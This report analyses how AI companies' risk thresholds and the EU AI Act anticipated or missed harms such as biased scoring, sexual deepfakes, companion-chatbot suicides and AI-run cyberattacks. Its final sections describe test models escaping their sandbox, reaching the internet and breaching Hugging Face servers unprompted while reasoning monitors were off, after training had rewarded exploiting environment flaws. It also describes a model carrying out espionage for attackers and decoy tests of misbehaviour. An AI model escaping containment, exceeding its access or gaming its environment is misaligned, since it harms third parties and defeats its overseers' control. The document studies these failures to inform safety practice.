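Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, includes a cyber threshold. As Jackson and colleagues quote it, a model meets the threshold if it gives enough "uplift" in high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help a model adds to what attackers could do without it. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so a skills test comes fairly close to showing whether a model meets them. Google DeepMind also has to estimate, at least roughly, how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that Google DeepMind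 was the only one of 12 companies that covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

Three companies with access to much the same research therefore drew up different lists. The lists differ partly because the companies made different choices about how bad an outcome must be to count, and those choices depend on values that testing can't settle.

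### Why Anthropic dropped fixed levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left higher levels largely undefined.

Anthropic (2026) credited this system with some success when it published version 3.0 in February 2026. The prospect of level 3 had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial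 in a real laboratory, and the results were still unclear, especially since more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Automated AI research was similarly difficult to assess. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

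Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. Stopping the most capable states from stealing a model would require security that RAND, an American research institute, called "currently not possible" and thought would probably need government help. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments and competitors to act, but the US federal government was slow to do so. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under a provision for the same problem, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

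Under version 3, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead it recommends that, at each threshold, every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

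Williams and Freund see a good reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They regret the loss of the implied promise to pause, although the old policy already had an escape clause if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

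That warning matters more under the new system because an outsider can check whether a company has installed a listed control, but needs expertise and access to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. The change also hasn't made the thresholds much easier to define. Anthropic reworded the one for automated research in April and revised it again in July.

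### The EU's capability test and compute presumption

In the European Union, a model's expected capabilities have legal consequences. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 2021 proposal did not include this rule. Technical tools such as benchmarks are supposed to establish whether a model has these capabilities. The Commission can also decide that a model poses a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

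Benchmark results are easy to dispute, so legislators added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) to train it. The industry calls this total "compute". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

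A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is just over the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

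Training compute is useful to lawmakers because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A developer can also calculate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. The figure is easy to calculate and hard to dispute.

Compute, however, measures the effort that went into training and leaves out the quality of the data, the efficiency of the method, and the tools and extra reasoning time that a model gets in use. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, two years after one model had just reached the threshold, a developer could match it with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the presumption would not apply. Compute also doesn't show whether a model excels at hacking or translation,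 or what safeguards it has.

The legal definition and the numerical threshold will also diverge over time. "The most advanced models" is a moving standard, so a model that meets it today may not meet it in a year, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. As training runs grow, the threshold will cover more models that are no longer near the frontier, while new models that are capable but trained efficiently can fall below it. The Commission can designate these models, and may consider how many people and businesses use them when it does so, but someone first has to notice that they are unusually capable.

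The EU's approach also skips most of the steps that OpenAI follows. Article 51 uses a general measure of capability. It contains no threat model and doesn't identify the obstacle that a model might remove. Legislators left developers to work out the particular dangers once the duties apply.

### How outsiders judged the company frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, Google DeepMind got 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

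Every company scored under 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and between 0% and 10% for finding previously unknown risks. The second result is a serious weakness in a forward-looking system, because the system begins with outcomes that somebody has already thought of. A company can test thoroughly for those outcomes and still miss a danger that nobody has identified.

There are reasons for some caution about the overall percentages. The graders assessed what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and checked whether commitments existed without judging their quality. They graded Anthropic on version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced, and disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The standard is also demanding for a young industry, since it comes from industries with decades of accidents behind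 them. Even so, some details are hard to excuse. For instance, xAI removed specific thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked only at cyber thresholds and found five recurring faults in January 2026:

- Companies concentrate on novel, spectacular attacks and may overlook how AI changes common ones such as phishing.
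- They treat a threshold as a yes-or-no line, with no probabilities.
- They use words like "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them.
- They often compare a new model with earlier AI, so that each small increase in danger looks acceptable.
- They don't make clear whether they are assessing the model alone or the model in the hands of a novice or an expert.

These criticisms apply to some companies more than others. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, which prevents the gradual slide that Jackson and colleagues fear, although its cyber levels don't mention that date. Vagueness is also partly a choice, because some companies have used numbers. Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of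 people carrying out key cyber tasks, but later dropped the figure.

Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified beforehand because they might miss new risks or give warnings too early. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This is close to what the Berkeley group wants, but the published tiers include no probabilities for outsiders to check.

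Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to supply such probabilities. An analyst draws a diagram of the factors behind an attack, such as the attacker's skill and the quality of AI-written messages, and links each factor to those it influences. She gives every link a probability and updates the network when new evidence arrives. Where data are scarce, she has to ask experts for estimates.

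### What an expected-harm estimate depends on

A much simpler calculation shows how much the result depends on those estimates. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a mass attack, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 200 a year. If a new model raises the chance of success to 1%, expected deaths rise by 1,800 to 2,000 a year.

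Most years would still have no successful attack. The chance of at least one rises from about 2% to 18% in a given year, and from about 18% to 87% over a decade.

All the inputs here are invented, and real analysts would have to guess at least some of theirs. Suppose the number of attempts, the rise in the chance of success and the deaths per attack could each be too high or too low by a factor of three.

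| | Attempts a year | Rise in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input a third as large | 6.7 | 0.3 points | 3,333 | 67 |
| Original guesses | 20 | 0.9 points | 10,000 | 1,800 |
| Every input three times as large | 60 | 2.7 points | 30,000 | 48,600 |

The highest answer is 729 times the lowest. If the three guesses are independent, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but experts who read the same studies may well share errors. The inputs can also affect one another. If the model makes an attack look easier and attempts double to 40 as a result, the model adds 3,800 expected deaths instead of 1,800.

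The calculation is more dependable for comparing safeguards than for estimating the total number of added deaths. A safeguard that keeps nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help removes 90% of the added deaths, whether the total is 67 or 48,600. An analyst can therefore rank two safeguards by estimating how often each one works, without knowing how many attackers exist. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable still requires an estimate of the total, which is uncertain.

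Tests can narrow down only one input, the chance of success, and even that is difficult. Suppose a government would accept 100 added deaths a year. With the original guesses for attempts and deaths, the chance of success could then rise from 0.1% to at most 0.15%. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 78,000 complete attempts with the model and 78,000 without it. Detecting a rise to 1% would take about 1,000 of each. Nobody can run even the smaller experiment with realistic attempts at mass murder, so developers test parts of the task and estimate the rest.

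## Which approach caught AI harms to individuals?

Many AI harms affect one person at a time. A filter rejects an applicant, a stranger puts a woman's face into a pornographic video, or a chatbot encourages a teenager's despair. Forecasters described some of these harms years in advance, but specific duties mostly came after the first serious cases, and the main exception had a large gap.

### What experts listed and what went wrong

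In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers expected with the harms that occurred. For developers' expectations, they collected 461,181 model cards, the pages that describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, from which a language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risk. They took researchers' expectations from the MIT Risk Repository, which gathers 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and harms from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. They sorted all three collections into the same seven categories, five of which appear here.

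| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories, bias and technical failure, made up 81% of developers' mentions and 51% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts had a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers, who gave malicious use 4% of their mentions although it caused 22% of incidents. It is weaker for researchers, who gave malicious use 17%, because a list has to name a harm only once to warn its readers. Many entries may also have been written after the incidents, since the repository dates from 2024 and the incidents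 go back years. The comparison therefore shows which harms experts emphasised rather than which they foresaw.

Most risk sections did not predict any harms, because developers had left the default template unfilled in 52,983 of the 64,116. Others were too vague to help. For example, one card for a text-to-video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces" but did not mention that scammers or harassers could use them.

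A regulator who ranked harms by incidents in January 2025 would have put overreliance, the last row of the table, at the bottom. Researchers had given it a share more than three times as large as its share of incidents. They turned out to be the better guide, since New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots before the end of that year.

Some researchers have instead built their lists of hazards from incidents. *RealHarm* (2025) argues that frameworks based on theory may exaggerate some risks and overlook others. It derives ten hazard categories from 136 chatbot failures, selected from more than 700 incidents. But it covers only conversational systems, from the viewpoint of the organisation that deploys them, so it excludes cases such as a stranger using an image generator to harm a woman.

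*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts incidents into 41 harms in 12 categories. The researchers began coding with a list merged from earlier taxonomies. When it needed a category for privacy and security, they filled that category from another published taxonomy. The categories in an incident-based list can therefore come from forecasts.

### Sorting incidents by the AI Act's levels

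A more direct test would be to count how many of thousands of incidents fall into the AI Act's categories. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that could in principle be used for this. They filtered 683 million news records and other items down to 264,776 reports of specific events, which software grouped into 54,386 incidents. A language model then gave each incident one of four risk levels based on the Act: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal.

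The model assigned the correct risk level to only 54% of the incidents in a test set. It worked from a few news reports per incident, which often lack the details that the Act's categories depend on. Human experts agreed fairly well on the labels overall, so the levels may be workable. But a count of "high-risk" incidents from this model is very weak evidence about whether the Act's list is any good.

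The total of 54,000 is also uncertain. In testing, the software split 351 real incidents into 476 groups. If it did the same throughout, the true number is closer to 40,000. About two-thirds of the reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, so the mix of harms partly reflects what that supplier chose to collect.

Zhang and colleagues also kept only reports with an identifiable actor, an AI system, and a time or place. Software can't match reports of the same event without these details, but a statistical study showing that a CV filter rejects more women often has no single date or victim. In their sample of 2,000 articles, general discussions of AI risk outnumbered reports of specific events by two to one.

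### A forecast from 2022

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) contains a forecast that people can now check. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, held workshops and reviewed the literature, then divided the risks of language models into "observed" and "anticipated" ones. They listed ten anticipated risks. The paper came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT.

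| Anticipated in 2022 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Widespread |
| Help with writing malicious code | Happened |
| Unsafe reliance on chatbots that seem human | Happened, in cases linked to deaths |
| Manipulation through human-like conversation | Documented in companion apps |
| Surveillance and censorship | Some use documented, scale unclear |
| Damage to creative work | Happened to some freelancers |
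| Unequal access to the benefits | Happened, as with most technologies |
| Inferring private traits from someone's writing | Shown in experiments, little recorded harm |
| Using trust to draw out private information | Shown in experiments, little recorded harm |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Disputed |

Fraud is the clearest example of a harm that was correctly predicted. Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to write personalised scam emails and to exchange several messages with a victim. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation later accounted for 15% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified and almost 12% of those in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. These totals overstate the prediction's success, though, because they include fake videos, and Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 paper did not cover models that work with images.

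The evidence on manipulation is more recent. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied popular companion apps in 2025 and found that when users said goodbye, the apps responded with emotional manipulation more than a third of the time, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could often guess a Reddit user's private traits, such as location, income or sex, from ordinary posts. Few victims have come forward, perhaps because people profiled this way would rarely find out.

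Seven of the ten predictions have come true in some form, and none is clearly wrong. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the forecast gave no dates or probabilities for the predictions and so could never be proved false. Unequal access was also a very safe prediction. Still, the list was published on a known date, and several entries were specific enough for a developer to act on. Nobody had to act on them, because a research paper creates no duties.

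### Dates for three harms

| | Biased scoring | Sexual deepfakes | Companion chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | French law of 1978 | No prominent one before the first cases | Test of a GPT-3 chatbot, 2020 |
| First serious case | London medical school, from 1982 | Face-swapped videos, late 2017 | Belgian man's death, reported March 2023 |
| First specific duty | France 1978, EU-wide 1998 | Virginia, July 2019 | New York, November 2025 |
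| EU duty under the AI Act | December 2027 | December 2026 | Partial, no high-risk listing |
| Outcome | Named but not prevented | Caught after harm | Caught after harm, despite a warning |

The dates of the first serious cases are the least certain, since earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

### Biased scoring

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred decisions that assessed a person's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea by giving people a right to refuse significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of traits such as their work performance, creditworthiness or reliability. These categories were forward-looking, since lawmakers were acting on a fear of automated judgement and had few recorded victims.

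In 1982, St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where the French law did not apply, began to screen all its applicants by computer. A member of staff had written the program to imitate earlier human selectors, and it marked down women and people with non-European names. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality later concluded that up to 60 applicants a year might have missed an interview because of it. British law already banned sex and race discrimination, but a rejected applicant couldn't compare her score with a man's.

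The Dutch childcare benefits scandal exposed a different gap. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that factored in whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. It sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for checking, without telling them why the score was high. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often for sums they could not repay, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, because officials also applied very harsh repayment rules. But the right in EU law covered only decisions made *solely* by machine, and here an official checked the application before the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

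The word "solely" also limits a newer rule on policing. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Other predictive systems for the police are classed as high-risk at most. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a predictive policing algorithm for harm without waiting for a wrongful arrest. They ran it on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested similar drug use in both groups.

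The simulation used past records to expose a future harm. It worked because an analyst can detect bias by comparing groups before anyone uses the system. Incident databases can record a scandal like the Dutch one, but by then the system may have been in use for years.

AI-specific duties came later and have been weak so far. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers the following year and found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so many may have decided that it did not. The EU listed hiring and welfare systems as high-risk in its 2021 proposal, when the Dutch scandal was recent, but the duties do not take effect for another year.

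An employer can't check whether a hiring filter treats ethnic groups differently without knowing applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law usually makes that information hard to use. In one useful change, the European Union's Digital Omnibus extended an exception for bias checks from providers of high-risk systems to the users of those systems and to other AI systems, but it did not require anyone to run the checks.

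In the preamble, European Union legislators gave biased scoring of applications for public permits and licences as an example of the problem. Weeks earlier, the Commission's review had found too little evidence to list systems that decide who may drive or own a gun. Lawmakers evidently wanted more proof to impose a duty than to grant a permission, for which a plausible risk was enough.

### Sexual deepfakes

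In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Early discussion of the technology concentrated on politics. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 forecast by 26 experts, used fake videos of state leaders as an example. But by September 2019 the company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, and 96% of them were non-consensual pornography.

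Regulators therefore had good incident data when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had a category for deepfakes, but it required only that they be labelled as artificial. The drafters had treated deepfakes as a problem of deception, although most of the recorded harm was abuse. A label helps viewers who might believe a fake speech, but it does very little for a woman in a pornographic deepfake, because the video humiliates her even if everyone knows it's fake.

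Some legislatures acted sooner against the people who share such images. Virginia extended its "revenge porn" law to faked images in July 2019. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing them by June 2027. None of these rules dealt directly with the companies that supply the tools.

That changed with a scandal around the start of 2026, when users had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, digitally undress women and children in photographs. The bill that became the Digital Omnibus was already under way. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, described the bill as "about establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines".

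According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the member states added a ban on AI systems that create such deepfakes to their position on 10 March 2026. The next day, the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit these systems. France and Spain had pushed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole bill to simplify the AI rules without it. Negotiators agreed on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

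Legislators went from a negotiating position to a binding rule in less than nine months, after the harm had been public for more than eight years. The number of victims had been high long before Grok, but by then a well-known company was producing the images in public, and legislators had a bill they could amend.

Past incidents prompted the European Union ban, but it requires providers to anticipate harm. It covers systems made to produce such images, as well as any system that can produce them as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if its provider has not taken adequate precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse. Providers may still develop the underlying ability to edit images, so the law regulates what they release and how well they safeguard it.

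The ban restricts use only by "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law, rather than the AI Act, therefore apparently applies to a schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, though the Act covers the company that supplied the app.

Company capability thresholds did not cover this harm, but some companies foresaw it in other ways. When OpenAI previewed its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it had removed explicit pictures from the training data and did not let users upload realistic faces. These precautions are a fairly good example of catching a harm in advance, but they applied only to OpenAI's own product. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download and modify, and users soon adapted it to make pornography.

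### Companion chatbots

The earliest specific warning came in 2020, when the health company Nabla tested a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3. Asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, the chatbot replied, "I think you should." Weidinger and colleagues included this in their 2022 paper under misinformation, as an example of dangerous medical advice. In a separate part of the paper, they anticipated that people would rely unsafely on chatbots that seem human, and they mentioned companionship tools. They did not connect the two risks, and the paper had no entry on companions that encourage suicide. They had also excluded psychotherapy chatbots from its scope.

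One regulator, Italy's data protection authority, acted early. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. The order applied only to Replika in Italy. The following month a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app, Chai.

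Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that the conversations had continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer case and several others, so no court decided in those cases whether a chatbot had caused a death.

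The AI Incident Database recorded both the Belgian and the Florida deaths, but the few American entries of this kind for 2024 would hardly have stood out among hundreds of others. The lawsuits probably did more than the database to bring about new laws. They made chat logs public and drew legislators' attention to particular children, whose parents campaigned for new rules.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027 operators must also report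 to the state how often they refer users to crisis services, which should provide some of the data that news databases lack.

In the EU, companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list, and the Commission's 2026 review only promised to monitor them. Two other parts of the AI Act do apply. One has required chatbots since August 2026 to tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. That may not help much. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' statements were made up, and Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people respond socially to chatbots even when they know the chatbots aren't human.

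The ban on harmful manipulation is stronger, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that agrees with a user's own despair counts as manipulating the user or exploiting a vulnerability. New EU product liability rules also cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They will make it easier for a bereaved family to claim compensation, but only after the harm has occurred.

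### Could a mass-casualty threshold register a single death?

As written, OpenAI's criteria for a tracked risk do not rule out deaths that happen one by one. Death is irreversible, and developers can test how a model responds to a user in crisis. The obstacle is the severity threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, though a service with many users could reach it even if it raised each user's risk only very slightly.

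In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If the chatbot's replies caused one additional death per 10,000 of these people, that would be 120 deaths a week, or more than 6,000 a year. At one in 100,000, it would be about 620 a year, below the bar. Nobody knows the real figure, and the chatbot might even save lives on balance, because a good reply can persuade someone to seek help. To detect an effect this small, researchers would have to follow very large numbers of people in crisis and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

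The result also depends on how a framework counts deaths. The lower threshold in OpenAI's legal compliance document is more than 50 deaths from a single incident. A thousand separate suicides would count as a thousand incidents with one death each, so none would meet it.

An OpenAI update in April 2025 demonstrated the gap by making ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard test results were good and users in trials seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It admitted that none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model covered this behaviour, and that the behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. That October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, alongside its older tests on self-harm. These tests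 are separate from the High and Critical levels.

Those levels would not work for companion chatbots even with a lower severity bar. A capability threshold works only if danger increases with ability, so that weaker models are safe enough to leave below it. But a chatbot can hurt a lonely user without being especially capable, and a more capable model may be safer if it recognises a crisis sooner. The Chai chatbot in the Belgian case reportedly ran on a version of GPT-J, a small public model from 2021 that would have fallen far below any threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

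## Which approach caught AI-run cyberattacks, weapons assistance and mass persuasion?

Forecasters described AI-run hacking and automated propaganda years before there were known cases, and developers set thresholds for help with biological weapons without waiting for an attack. Categories based on expected capabilities should therefore suit these harms. Of the three, only hacking has a substantial record of real incidents. Companies had identified that danger early, but safeguards were sometimes missing where they were needed.

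### What forecasters expected in 2018

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. They looked about five years ahead and divided the dangers into digital, physical and political.

Much of their case rested on the cost of skilled labour. A criminal could send one clumsy email to a million people, or spend a week researching a single company director and send him a convincing one. If software did the research, the criminal could send convincing emails to a million people. Brundage and his co-authors expected the same change in hacking, where experts were scarce and needed a long time to find a flaw in a program and work out how to use it.

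| Forecast in 2018 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tailored scam messages in large numbers | Widespread |
| Imitation of a real person's voice | Widespread, with a reported fraud as early as 2019 |
| Automated discovery and use of software flaws | Happened |
| Attacks by swarms of autonomous drones | Some autonomy in wartime drones, little sign of use by terrorists |
| Propaganda tailored to each reader | Persuasive in experiments, effect on elections unproven |

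The forecast was right about the direction of cyberattacks but early on the timing. The five-year period it covered ended in February 2023, and the first well-documented break-ins in which AI did most of the work came in 2025. Biological weapons were not among its main scenarios. Its recommendation that researchers and governments work together on misuse was not binding.

### Break-ins by models below the threshold

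Company policies did create duties, at least for the companies that wrote them. OpenAI set its first cyber thresholds in December 2023, about 20 months before Anthropic reported the first of the attacks below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first cyber thresholds |
| August 2025 | Anthropic reports an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports a spying campaign in which its model did most of the work |
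| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |

In the extortion case, a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and then demanded ransoms. The spying case involved more automation. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published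 too little technical detail for others to check the account.

OpenAI still rated its own models below High at the time, but their scores were rising fast on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and a newer model scored 76% that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on 10 December that OpenAI had responded by planning as though every new model could reach High.

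A criminal and a state-backed group had both carried out real attacks with AI before any OpenAI model was officially at the High level. Neither campaign came close to the company's definition of severe harm, and a defender of OpenAI's thresholds can fairly say they were meant for something worse. But anyone who took "below High" to mean "safe from serious misuse" would have been wrong.

OpenAI's thresholds did not bind Anthropic, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold of its own. Anthropic found the spies in mid-September 2025 through its ordinary account monitoring, which looks for misuse regardless of a model's capability level. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. Forecasters had identified the harm in advance but nobody prevented it, though routine monitoring probably limited the damage.

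### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were mostly looking for answers to the test.

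The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had warned in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that a model able to get round "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. That warning is specific enough to count as naming the harm, 15 months before it happened. The framework also required safeguards against misbehaving models at the High level for "large-scale internal deployment", but OpenAI apparently didn't treat these tests as such a deployment.

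OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning and raised an alarm at signs of trouble, but they were not running on these tests. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it thought were the riskiest activities. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

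The mistake exposes a circular problem in capability thresholds. A developer tests a model to find out how dangerous it is and which safeguards it needs, but must choose safeguards for the test by guessing. If the developer underestimates the danger, the model gets the lightest supervision while it has fewer restrictions than any customer's version.

OpenAI had warnings from observed events rather than a forecast. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and restarted the tests. The people leading that response did not know how serious the earlier signs were.

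Those events were near misses, or perhaps small incidents. A simple backward-looking rule, such as stopping all similar tests after the first unauthorised connection, would probably have prevented the breach even though OpenAI had misjudged the model. The investigation also found that OpenAI had accidentally encouraged the behaviour by rewarding agents in some training runs after they exploited flaws in their surroundings, a cause that would have been hard to guess.

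Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical on 1 September, played no part in the breach. Its rating led to tighter security and restricted access, and OpenAI delayed the launch by some weeks.

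OpenAI also used the breach to design a test for Astra. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy systems nearby to see whether the models would attack those instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model may behave differently if it recognises a decoy.

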